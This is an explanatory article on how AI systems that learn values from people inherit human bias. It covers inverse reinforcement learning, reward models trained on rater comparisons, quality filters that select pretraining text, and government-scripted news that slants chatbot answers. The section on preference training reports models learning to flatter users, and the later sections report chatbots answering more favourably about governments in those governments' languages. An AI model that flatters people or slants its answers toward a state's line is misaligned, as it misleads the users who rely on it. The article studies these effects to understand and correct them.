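# How AI systems that learn values from people inherit human bias and corruption

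## How a machine learns values from people, and how their faults get in

Value learning is the attempt to give an AI system goals or standards by having it infer them from human text, ratings, choices or judgments, instead of writing them down as rules. A system that learns this way is called a value learner. One example is a chatbot that learns from paid workers which answers people like. Another is a program that learns from a university's past decisions which applicants to admit.

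Designers build AI systems that learn values from people because nobody knows how to write those values down as rules. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that outside the laboratory there is very little chance of stating human objectives completely and correctly. He proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn it by observing what they do. But people do many things that they would not defend on reflection, and they write and say many more. A system that learns values this way has access only to the record people leave. The systematic gap between that record and the values designers want the system to learn from it is a distortion.

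### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave an early formal version of the idea. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action or outcome, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best choice. In an example from Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a household robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and infers something about how much that person wants coffee at that hour. Engineers have used the same method to infer what skilled drivers aim for and to guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads.

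*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the method's central problem, which is that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, since it makes no action better than another. To choose among the candidates, the program needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions, and the 2000 version assumed that people act optimally. Russell's counterexample is a game of chess, in which one player usually loses, but not on purpose. A program that assumed every move was the best way to get what the player wanted would have to conclude that the loser wanted to lose.

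### What goes wrong in the record

Bad chess is only one example of how people's behaviour can give a wrong impression of what they want. Restaurant reviews offer several others. One diner gives three stars to a meal she would normally give four, because her baby kept her awake. This is noise, an error that varies at random from one judgment to the next, and it largely cancels out over a few hundred diners. Another diner wants a juicy steak and marks his down because the cook did not sear it first, in the false belief that searing seals in the juices. A third gives the same plate of food fewer stars out of prejudice, because the waiter has a foreign accent. The owner of the café across the road gives a single star out of self-interest, while privately thinking the cooking is excellent. And a man who comes to dinner after reading forty glowing reviews that the restaurant bought may sincerely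 report a better evening than he would otherwise have had. He has no motive to mislead anyone, but the restaurant has manipulated the record through him.

Whether an error averages out depends on how many people make it in the same direction, not on its cause. The café owner is one reviewer in hundreds and barely moves the average. A cooking myth that most diners believe does move it, and more reviews don't correct it. A shared bias is a distortion common to most or all of the people behind a record.

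The cause of a bad rating also affects how it can be corrected. A fact about meat is enough to correct the steak-eater's rating, because he was trying to judge the food. Facts about cooking won't restore the stars a reviewer took off for the waiter's accent. Bought reviews are hard to discount until someone finds out who paid for them.

### From web text to a trained assistant

Language models learn from people in stages, with different people involved in each. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes the stages that frontier models share: pretraining on raw text, fine-tuning on example answers, then training on human preferences.

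In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. Anthropic describes the training material of its 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as a mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text written by a model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this stage produces a base model, which completes text and does not follow instructions. Given the opening of a racist joke, a base model will tend to supply a plausible ending, because it has learned to continue text plausibly. Most of the people who wrote the training text were not trying to teach a machine anything. A program called a quality filter also decides which web pages enter the pretraining text, and so which of these people the model learns from.

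Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on questions paired with good answers until it responds to requests. A company then pays people, called raters, to compare or score the model's answers. In the usual description, which follows a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, a rater ranks several answers to one request. A second model, the reward model, trains on thousands of these rankings until it can predict which answer a rater would prefer. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of raters among the limits of the 2022 paper.

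To turn comparisons into scores, the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score r, and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds, so researchers give it in units of log-odds. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

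In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Left to itself this would soon push the model into strange text that happens to score well, so engineers add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The strength of the penalty is a number called beta (β). For this trade between reward and penalty the best possible result has an exact form, which Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, set out in the course of their own work on rater bias:

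trained probability of an answer = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

The base probability is the probability the model gave that answer before this step, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to one request add up to 1. A small β makes the penalty weak, so the model is optimized harder towards the reward.

Companies vary the training method. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and has the same mathematical objective. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often replace the reward model, but no such checker exists for whether an answer is fair or kind. Many developers now also write down principles and generate training text from them. Human feedback still plays a central role after pretraining, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues,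 2026), a study of how people use the assistant Claude.

### How training enlarges a shared bias

If two kinds of answer are equally good but one is slightly more flattering, and all the raters lean towards the flattering kind by 1.0 in log-odds, they will choose it 73% of the time. With a hundred comparisons, chance will typically move that figure by four or five points. With ten thousand, it will typically move it by less than half a point. Collecting more data therefore reduces the noise but does not correct the raters' bias.

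The reward model gets no information about why raters chose as they did, so it fits the 73% by scoring flattering answers 1.0 higher. The formula for the trained model then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(1.0/β). If all else is equal and training reaches the optimum, the share of flattering answers is as follows.

| β | Model that began at 50% | Model that began at 1% |
|---|---|---|
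| 2 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.1 | above 99.9% | 99.6% |

A model that starts out equally likely to flatter or not matches the raters' rate when β is 1. When β is 0.5, it flatters 88% of the time, well above the raters' rate, and when β is 0.1, it flatters almost always. The raters only tended to prefer flattery across many separate choices, but the optimization treats that tendency as a quantity to increase.

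Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but the effect is large in practice too. Ferrara and colleagues gave simulated annotators biases that averaged about 1.0 in log-odds. Ordinary preference training on the annotators' votes raised a model's probability for the favoured kind of answer from 0.5 to 0.96.

Flattery is a well-studied case of this. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that, for a given request, the training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average value of exp(reward/β) than the answers that don't. Because the exponential gives so much weight to high scores, a handful of flattering answers with extreme rewards can make flattery more common, even when honest answers score better on average. They point out that the optimization cannot create this bias. It has to be in the reward already,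 and when the reward comes from raters, a systematic bias traces back to them. They also show that the shift shrinks as the starting model becomes more certain of its answer. The right-hand column of the table follows this pattern down to a β of 0.5, but at 0.1 a starting rate of one in a hundred offers no protection.

Even errors that look like noise can behave like this if the same conditions affect all raters. Raters often work for contractors under similar quotas and monitoring, and some may also spend time labelling disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged strain may change which answers raters prefer. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured such a change. Their statistical point does not depend on the result. Shifts that are independent and centred on the rater's settled preference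 average out as the data grow, but a persistent shift in one direction carries over into the reward model.

### Copying what people do and inferring what they want

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, thinks that a machine can learn from flawed people without ending up with their flaws, because inferring what people are trying to do is different from copying what they do. He illustrates the difference with model helicopters, which expert pilots can make loop and spiral. A program that repeats the pilot's control movements does badly, since conditions differ from flight to flight. His colleague Pieter Abbeel worked on an algorithm that infers the path the pilot is trying to fly. It flies that path better than the pilot, who reacts more slowly and constantly makes and corrects small mistakes, which copying would have preserved. Similarly, the coffee robot should learn that its owner wants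 coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

Russell extends this to wrongdoing, writing that there is no reason to suppose machines that study human motives will make the same choices, "any more than criminologists become criminals". His example is an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary will not put his children through university. A machine observing him would learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, not that it should take bribes, and would look for ways to help that leave nobody else worse off. Russell adds that the human record includes propaganda and delusion, so a machine should treat what people tell it as moves in a game that they may have reasons to play dishonestly.

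The reply is sound, but it assumes the machine already has a good model of how the official's wishes lead to his actions. The bribes alone are equally good evidence that he likes money, or likes having builders at his mercy. Russell accepts this condition in his earlier essay, where he says that robots will probably be able to learn from irrational behaviour only with much better models of human thinking than now exist. He also treats people who actively want others to suffer as a separate case. Their behaviour accurately reflects their preferences, so correcting for error would not remove their cruelty.

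The usual way of training a language model falls well short of Russell's criminologist, starting with pretraining, which copies people. The reward model does infer something behind the raters' choices, but the Bradley-Terry formula treats all rater error as random, so anything systematic in their choices, including bias, counts as quality. Engineers can add a term for bias, but they cannot use votes alone to distinguish a bias that all raters share from a real difference in quality. A more ambitious proposal, idealization, would replace people's actual judgments with the ones they would make under better conditions, such as with fuller information.

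To trace a fault from people into a machine, one has to know who made the record and what they thought they were doing, since someone writing a forum post and someone ranking answers for an hourly wage go wrong in different ways. One also has to know what distorted the record, whether the people who made it shared the distortion or merely differed from one another, and whether the record entered training as text to predict, comparisons to fit or decisions to imitate. The next step is to measure how much of the distortion appears in the finished system's behaviour, and whether that is more or less than the record contained. The last is to find out what corrections have been tried and how much of the fault remained afterwards.

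## The filter that chose GPT-3's training text, and the filters that followed

Most text on the web is never used to train language models. A bulk download of web pages contains privacy policies, stray code, pornography and hate speech along with articles and conversations. There is too much of it for people to sort by hand, so developers use an automated quality filter.

The usual kind of filter needs a reference set, a collection of text that the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia. A program called a classifier trains on the reference set and on a random sample of the raw web until it can tell the two apart. It then gives every web page a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the page is to belong to the reference set, and the developer keeps the pages above some cut-off. At no point does anyone have to define quality. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise,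 not Finding Gold*, write out the score that a perfect classifier would give:

score of a page = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))

Here p(reference) is the page's probability in the reference set, and p(web) is its probability in the raw web. A page that is equally probable in both scores 0.5, and one that is nine times as probable in the reference set scores 0.9. So a page scores higher if it is more like the reference set or less like the raw web.

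### GPT-3 and the people behind its reference set

Researchers have studied the filter OpenAI built for GPT-3 more than most. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports that filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to 570 gigabytes. The filter favored pages that resembled a reference set of Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes.

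OpenAI made the cut-off partly random to let a few low-scoring pages through. A page scoring 0.9 had about a 42% chance of staying in, a page scoring 0.5 had less than 3%, and a page scoring 0 had about 0.2%. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open dataset built with the same method, reports that about 6% of web text survives at this setting. The Pile used a milder setting that kept 24%. OpenAI also added the reference sources to the training text and repeated them. During training, GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but only 44% of the filtered web pages.

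The people who write these sources are not typical of English speakers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) summarizes what is known about them. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban, and the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most include seven US presidents and one woman, Queen Victoria. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% were liberal while 19% were conservative. In an open copy of WebText, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the pages, and the most common sites are British and American news outlets. Racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff. OpenAI did not say where its books came from.

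A Reddit user who upvoted a link was recommending it to other Reddit users, not setting a standard for good writing.

### Scoring school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description to see whose writing such a filter keeps. They trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and the WebText copy from 240 million words of raw web text. It was 92% accurate on text it had not seen. They then used it to score 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers contain similar kinds of writing everywhere, and a school's postcode links its paper to census figures.

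Papers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated places scored higher. These advantages tend to go together, so the researchers used a regression on 968 schools to estimate the effect of each with the others held fixed. The table gives the results in percentage points of score.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban, not entirely rural | +6.9 |
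| Share of adults with a degree 17 points higher | +1.0 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many pupils | +0.6 |
| Public, not private | +1.5 |

Most of these effects are small, but they add up. One school might have 2,000 pupils and be in an entirely urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another might have 500 pupils and be in an entirely rural county, where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. By these figures, the first school's paper would score about 13 points higher. But the regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, so knowing where a paper comes from gives only a rough idea of its score.

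Subject matter has a much larger effect. Among the pupils' opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered a piece's score by 5 points. For essays from an English-language exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

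The filter also did not separate true reports from false ones. Articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate unreliable scored no lower than those from reliable ones. The score reflects how much a page reads like news, so government-scripted news can pass as easily as other news.

### Whose websites drop out

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger part of the web than high-school journalism, using the pages on which people and companies introduce themselves. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted from that page the site's subject, its location and, for individuals, their occupations. They then ran ten filters on one other page chosen at random from each site. Six were quality filters, including the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, and four checked whether the page was in English.

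For most of the filters, they worked out the effect of discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. With the GPT-3 filter, home inspectors would lose 33% of their pages and estate agents 23%. They also worked out the effect of keeping only the top-scoring tenth. News correspondents would then keep 38% of their pages and game developers 37%. These differences mostly reflect the subjects that people in each job write about. Occupations with less prestige did slightly worse under five of the six quality filters.

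Some results went against the researchers' expectations. The filters generally kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, even though organisations can afford editors. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its websites. Location had a larger effect on the results of programs that check for English. One of them removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of its low-scoring pages mixed English with another language, and others contained foreign names that such programs can mistake for non-English text.

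### African American Language

A filter might also penalise a dialect, whatever the text is about. Many Black Americans use African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts that a dialect classifier had labelled as African American Language or as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave the mainstream texts higher scores.

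Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia in their reference sets, so a formal reference set does not always lead a filter to penalize dialect. Length may also explain part of the gap. The mainstream texts were about 50% longer on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages score higher on nearly all the filters that use a trained model.

Deas and colleagues also counted African American Language documents in 12 open training datasets. They made up 0.18% of RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered, and 0.03% of FineWeb. In FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered selection from FineWeb, the share was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's.

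The counts are rough because the dialect classifier makes many mistakes. Three native speakers checked 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of one dataset. Even among texts where the classifier was more than 90% confident, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. In the filtered version of that dataset, they judged 51% of the texts that did contain the dialect unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. A model trained on this text therefore gets few examples of the dialect, many of them imitations.

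### Filters that learn from a model's ratings

FineWeb-Edu's filter uses a language model's ratings instead of a reference set like GPT-3's. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the model Llama-3-70B rated sample pages for educational value. A much smaller classifier then learned to reproduce the ratings, since running the large model on the whole web would cost too much. The developers kept pages that scored at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. That left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, which are the words and word fragments a model reads.

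Developers working in other languages have adopted the method. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic filter trained on one model's ratings of 100,000 pages, and *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German one. Rating pages for educational value at least requires someone to write down what they are looking for. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that in early tests, asking a model to rate a page's overall quality could give inconsistent results because "quality" is ambiguous, so the developers asked about educational value instead.

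Other developers have kept the reference set but changed what goes into it. *DataComp-LM* (2024) uses instructions paired with answers and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and keeps the top 10% of pages. The reference set in *MiniCPM4* (2025) includes pages that a model rated highly and textbook-style passages that a model wrote. In both kinds of filter, models now help set the standard for good text, as Wikipedia's editors did for GPT-3.

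A page's "educational value" score depends partly on its style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar Nvidia filters rose more. Depending on the filter, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, though they had become no more informative.

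The original ratings seem to be part of the problem. Students who rated 100 pages by the same written criteria scored them 0.77 lower on average than the model did. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

There is much less evidence about whom these newer filters exclude than there is for GPT-3's filter. The dialect counts for FineWeb-Edu give one indication. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also found that the filter passes far more text on some subjects, such as science, than on others.

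### The case for filtering

Developers filter because it produces better models. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on web text filtered with several different reference sets, then tested them on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but the stricter filters often made the models worse at predicting the reference text. The researchers conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages rather than by finding pages that resemble the reference set. They suggest that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject than of quality in general.

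A filter can also be too strict. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested increasingly strict versions of GPT-3's filter. Gururangan and colleagues report that, in those tests, aggressive filtering made models worse at later tasks. In one comparison in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping 56% of the text worked better than keeping 10% or 20%. One of the paper's Arabic filters did worse than no filter.

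These gains are mostly gains on exam-style questions. If a filter discards dialect or personal writing, such tests are unlikely to reveal the loss.

Quality filters are poorly suited to keeping out abuse, which is the other common argument for filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, rebuilt a filter with a copy of WebText as its reference set. It kept 55% of the sentences they tested but 69% of those that dedicated abuse filters had flagged, so filtering increased the share of abuse in the text.

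Dedicated abuse filters do remove abuse, but they also remove text about some groups more than others. In the same study, a widely used list of banned sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The WebText filter instead removed more mentions of Western men (45%) than of Western women (33%). These figures describe the people a text mentions, who are often not its authors. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for transgender people. Among sentences that at least one abuse filter flagged, the banned-word list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people.

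Without filters, the training text would still be a skewed sample of humanity, giving the most weight to whoever publishes the most pages, including spammers. Gururangan and colleagues argue that every selection of text reflects some view of what good language is, and that no collection suits all purposes. They recommend that developers explain their choices and add writing from people and genres that the usual sources lack. Lucy and colleagues point out that exclusion is not always a loss to the writer, since some people would prefer to keep their work out of training data.

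As another correction, the German filter's developers had a model rewrite pages that fell just short of the standard. Rewriting can save the information on a page, but it replaces the writer's voice.

Outsiders can check very little of this for leading commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that companies had become less open about how they filter for harmful content. Some reports, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention it.

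### From whose text to whose values

The studies of school newspapers, websites and dialect show whose pages the filters remove. None of them involved training a language model on the filtered text, so they don't show whether filtering changes a model's judgments. Removing thousands of pages like a home inspector's list of services, which contains few moral views, could easily leave those judgments unchanged. Removing first-person writing may matter more, since people often use it to explain what they care about. Nait Saada and colleagues did train models on differently filtered text, but they tested the models' knowledge and skills, not their political or moral views.

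*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to connecting text with values. The researchers sampled the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned either way, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The data for Olmo 3's later training contained less political text, but the left-leaning majority was larger, at 6.3 to one in the example answers and 4.5 to one in the preference comparisons.

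The researchers then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They used the answers to work out each model's position on eight issues, such as migration and welfare, and compared it with the balance of opinion in the training documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Olmo 3, it was already above 0.9 in the base model, but this doesn't show whether later tuning could remove what the model had learned from the text.

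This is weaker evidence of causation than it appears. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and Pythia's, at 0.66, was not statistically significant. The pretraining datasets are also so politically similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model would match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. Without a dataset that leans the other way, the comparison cannot show how a model trained on different text would have answered. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association.

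They also found that lightly and heavily filtered datasets lean in the same political direction, although the strength of the lean differs on some issues. Filtering is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the lean. The lean does not by itself measure a distortion, because nobody has established the right ratio, and the researchers do not argue for an equal one.

The paper reviews experiments that deliberately trained models towards particular political opinions, which shifted the models' politics slightly. To isolate the effect of a quality filter, researchers would need to train two models that differ only in the filter, then ask both the same moral questions.

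## Government-scripted news in the text that models learn from

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese government propaganda from newspapers into training data, and from there into the answers of commercial chatbots. Outsiders cannot inspect the text that OpenAI or Anthropic train on, so the researchers built their case from six smaller studies.

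The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party and other central bodies write articles and direct newspapers to print them. Earlier work had identified 530,694 such articles in party and commercial newspapers from 2012 to 2022. The researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader. They call both sets state-coordinated media.

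### From newspapers into training data

The first study compared these articles with 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article to suggest that one copied the other or that both copied a common source. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off. One saw signs of copying in 86% of the pairs, and the other in 95%.

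About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched. Pages about football and the weather matched at around that rate, while pages that named political leaders and institutions matched more often, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the name. By the same method, only 0.13% of pages shared text with Chinese Wikipedia.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The ten websites with the most matches include a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Most matching pages share passages with a state article but do not reprint it. The researchers think that standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet, often without anyone ordering it.

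Models can sometimes reproduce passages that occurred often in their training data, so the team used this to test whether commercial models had trained on such text. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced the rest nearly word for word. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases.

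Chinese web pages are full of stock phrases, such as legal disclaimers, that a model might complete just as easily, so the researchers ran the same test on 1,000 phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The models completed the state phrases at least as often, although the researchers estimated that these were harder to predict. This is good evidence that the models trained on state wording, but it doesn't show how much.

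### Training a model on the scripts

Waight and colleagues tested whether scripted news in the training data changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They then gave it standard instruction-following training in English and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a Llama without the extra pretraining and judged which were more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model's answers were judged more favourable in almost 80% of comparisons, against the 50% expected if the extra text had no effect.

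That result could have causes other than government scripting. People in China may write more warmly about their country than foreigners do, in which case any Chinese text would have had this effect. Or the cause may be the events that political news covers, whoever writes about them. To test these explanations, the researchers trained the model separately on a random sample of Chinese web pages that did not match state-coordinated media, and on unscripted news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. Both made the model more favourable, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. The table paraphrases how each version answered one question after training on 64,000 documents.

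| Extra training text | What it controls for | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Random Chinese web pages | Chinese text in general | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | News on the same subjects | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | | No, it is a democracy |

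These comparisons probably understate the state's influence, because the unscripted articles also come from state-controlled newspapers and the random pages come from a censored internet.

The experiment may exaggerate the scripts' effect in another respect. The scripts came at the end of Llama's pretraining, and later text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. Commercial models train on such articles mixed in with trillions of other words. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training, and they present it as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

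### The same question in two languages

The scripts changed Llama's answers most when the questions were in Chinese. The effect also appeared in Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese, and less strongly in Korean. If state media had influenced commercial models too, those models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers could check this without seeing any training data.

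Researchers put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language had prompted each answer, picked the Chinese-prompted one as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to chance, so the model was not simply more positive in Chinese. When language models judged the answers about China, they picked the Chinese-prompted one between 69% (Claude Sonnet) and 88% (Claude Opus) of the time. Several models also answered more favourably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

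The fifth study used 952 real user questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from a public set of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every commercial model tested was again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers also looked at what Chinese-speaking users ask ChatGPT about politics and found that half of the requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or work document. The slant can therefore pass into text that people hand in as their own.

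A model that had learned only from the honest opinions of Chinese people might show the same gap. The last study therefore tested whether the gap depends on press freedom. It covered 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, so local media are likely to supply much of the text in that language. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government compared with the answers in English. For the countries with the freest press, the difference disappeared or slightly reversed. The pattern held only for questions about the country itself, not for questions about the United States or China in the same languages.

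This makes honest opinion a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. Countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways, and years of propaganda may have changed what their citizens sincerely think. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but they argue that state influence best fits all six.

### Newer models

The paper's tests of commercial models date from between November 2023 and early 2025. The team has since repeated several of them on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and published the results on a companion website. According to the site's *Model Audit* page, all nine models it covers still answer more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a strong negative correlation (−0.89) between press freedom and favourable answers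 across 38 countries.

Messing also reports that newer models complete far more of the state phrases, but some of that rise may come from changes to the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write longer answers, any part of which could count as a match.

A model can be biased in both languages and still show only a small gap between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was more favourable to China when answering in Chinese in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers already praised China's political system. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing models with each other, using the Bradley-Terry formula. DeepSeek was the most favourable to China in both languages, at about 40 times the odds of the average model. But the Chinese government regulates DeepSeek directly, so training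 data may not be the only cause.

### State media in other languages

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual sequel for the web addresses of known state media outlets and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also recorded whether a government controls each outlet's editorial content.

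| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The highest shares are in languages with little text online. The Uyghur collection has 166,000 pages, so about 30,000 articles make up 17.8% of it. These articles need not come from the Chinese government. The dataset covers outlets from 136 countries, including American ones such as Voice of America, and some outlets have no rating for editorial control.

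The Chinese figure is much smaller than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but the two studies used different datasets and methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues looked for shared wording on any site and found most of their matches on other sites.

### Influence without intent

The Chinese government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and many of the scripts are older than ChatGPT. Ordinary censorship and propaganda are enough to bias a language model without anyone targeting the model, as people do when they cast dishonest votes on a chatbot's answers.

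Suppose 800 people each write a web page about a leader, half of them favourable and half critical. Censors delete 300 of the critical pages, which raises the favourable share to 80%. State outlets then publish 500 favourable pages of their own, and the share rises to 90%. The citizens who praised the leader may have been sincere, but a model trained to predict this text will learn that praise usually follows the leader's name. Collecting more pages from the same internet won't help, because censors have filtered those too. Removing duplicates helps only a little. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, but pages that share just a few passages with a script don't count as duplicates.

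Differences in funding also raise the share of government-controlled news in training data. State outlets do not depend on subscriptions, so they can leave their articles free to read and copy, while many independent publishers charge readers and block the programs that collect training data. In the English data, Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. They attribute the last steep rise, from 2024, mainly to publishers opting out, since pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and pages from controlled ones fell much less. These figures apply 2025 ratings to every year, including a recent reclassification of the US government's broadcasters as controlled. Under the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media of all kinds still make up well under 1% of English pages.

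Chatbots that search the web face the same imbalance. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the American foreign-policy think tank FDD, reports that these chatbots often send readers to state media because so much Western journalism is behind paywalls.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. A government can meet these conditions without having anything to hide. In a small additional study of national vaccine schedules, they found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way. They worry that governments that learn of the effect will start to pursue it deliberately.

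### Beliefs about a government and standards for judging it

In most of these tests, the judge chose which of two answers reflected more positively on a country or its leaders. An answer can be more positive because it asserts different facts, leaves out unwelcome ones, or applies a different standard to the same facts, and only the last of these is a change in values.

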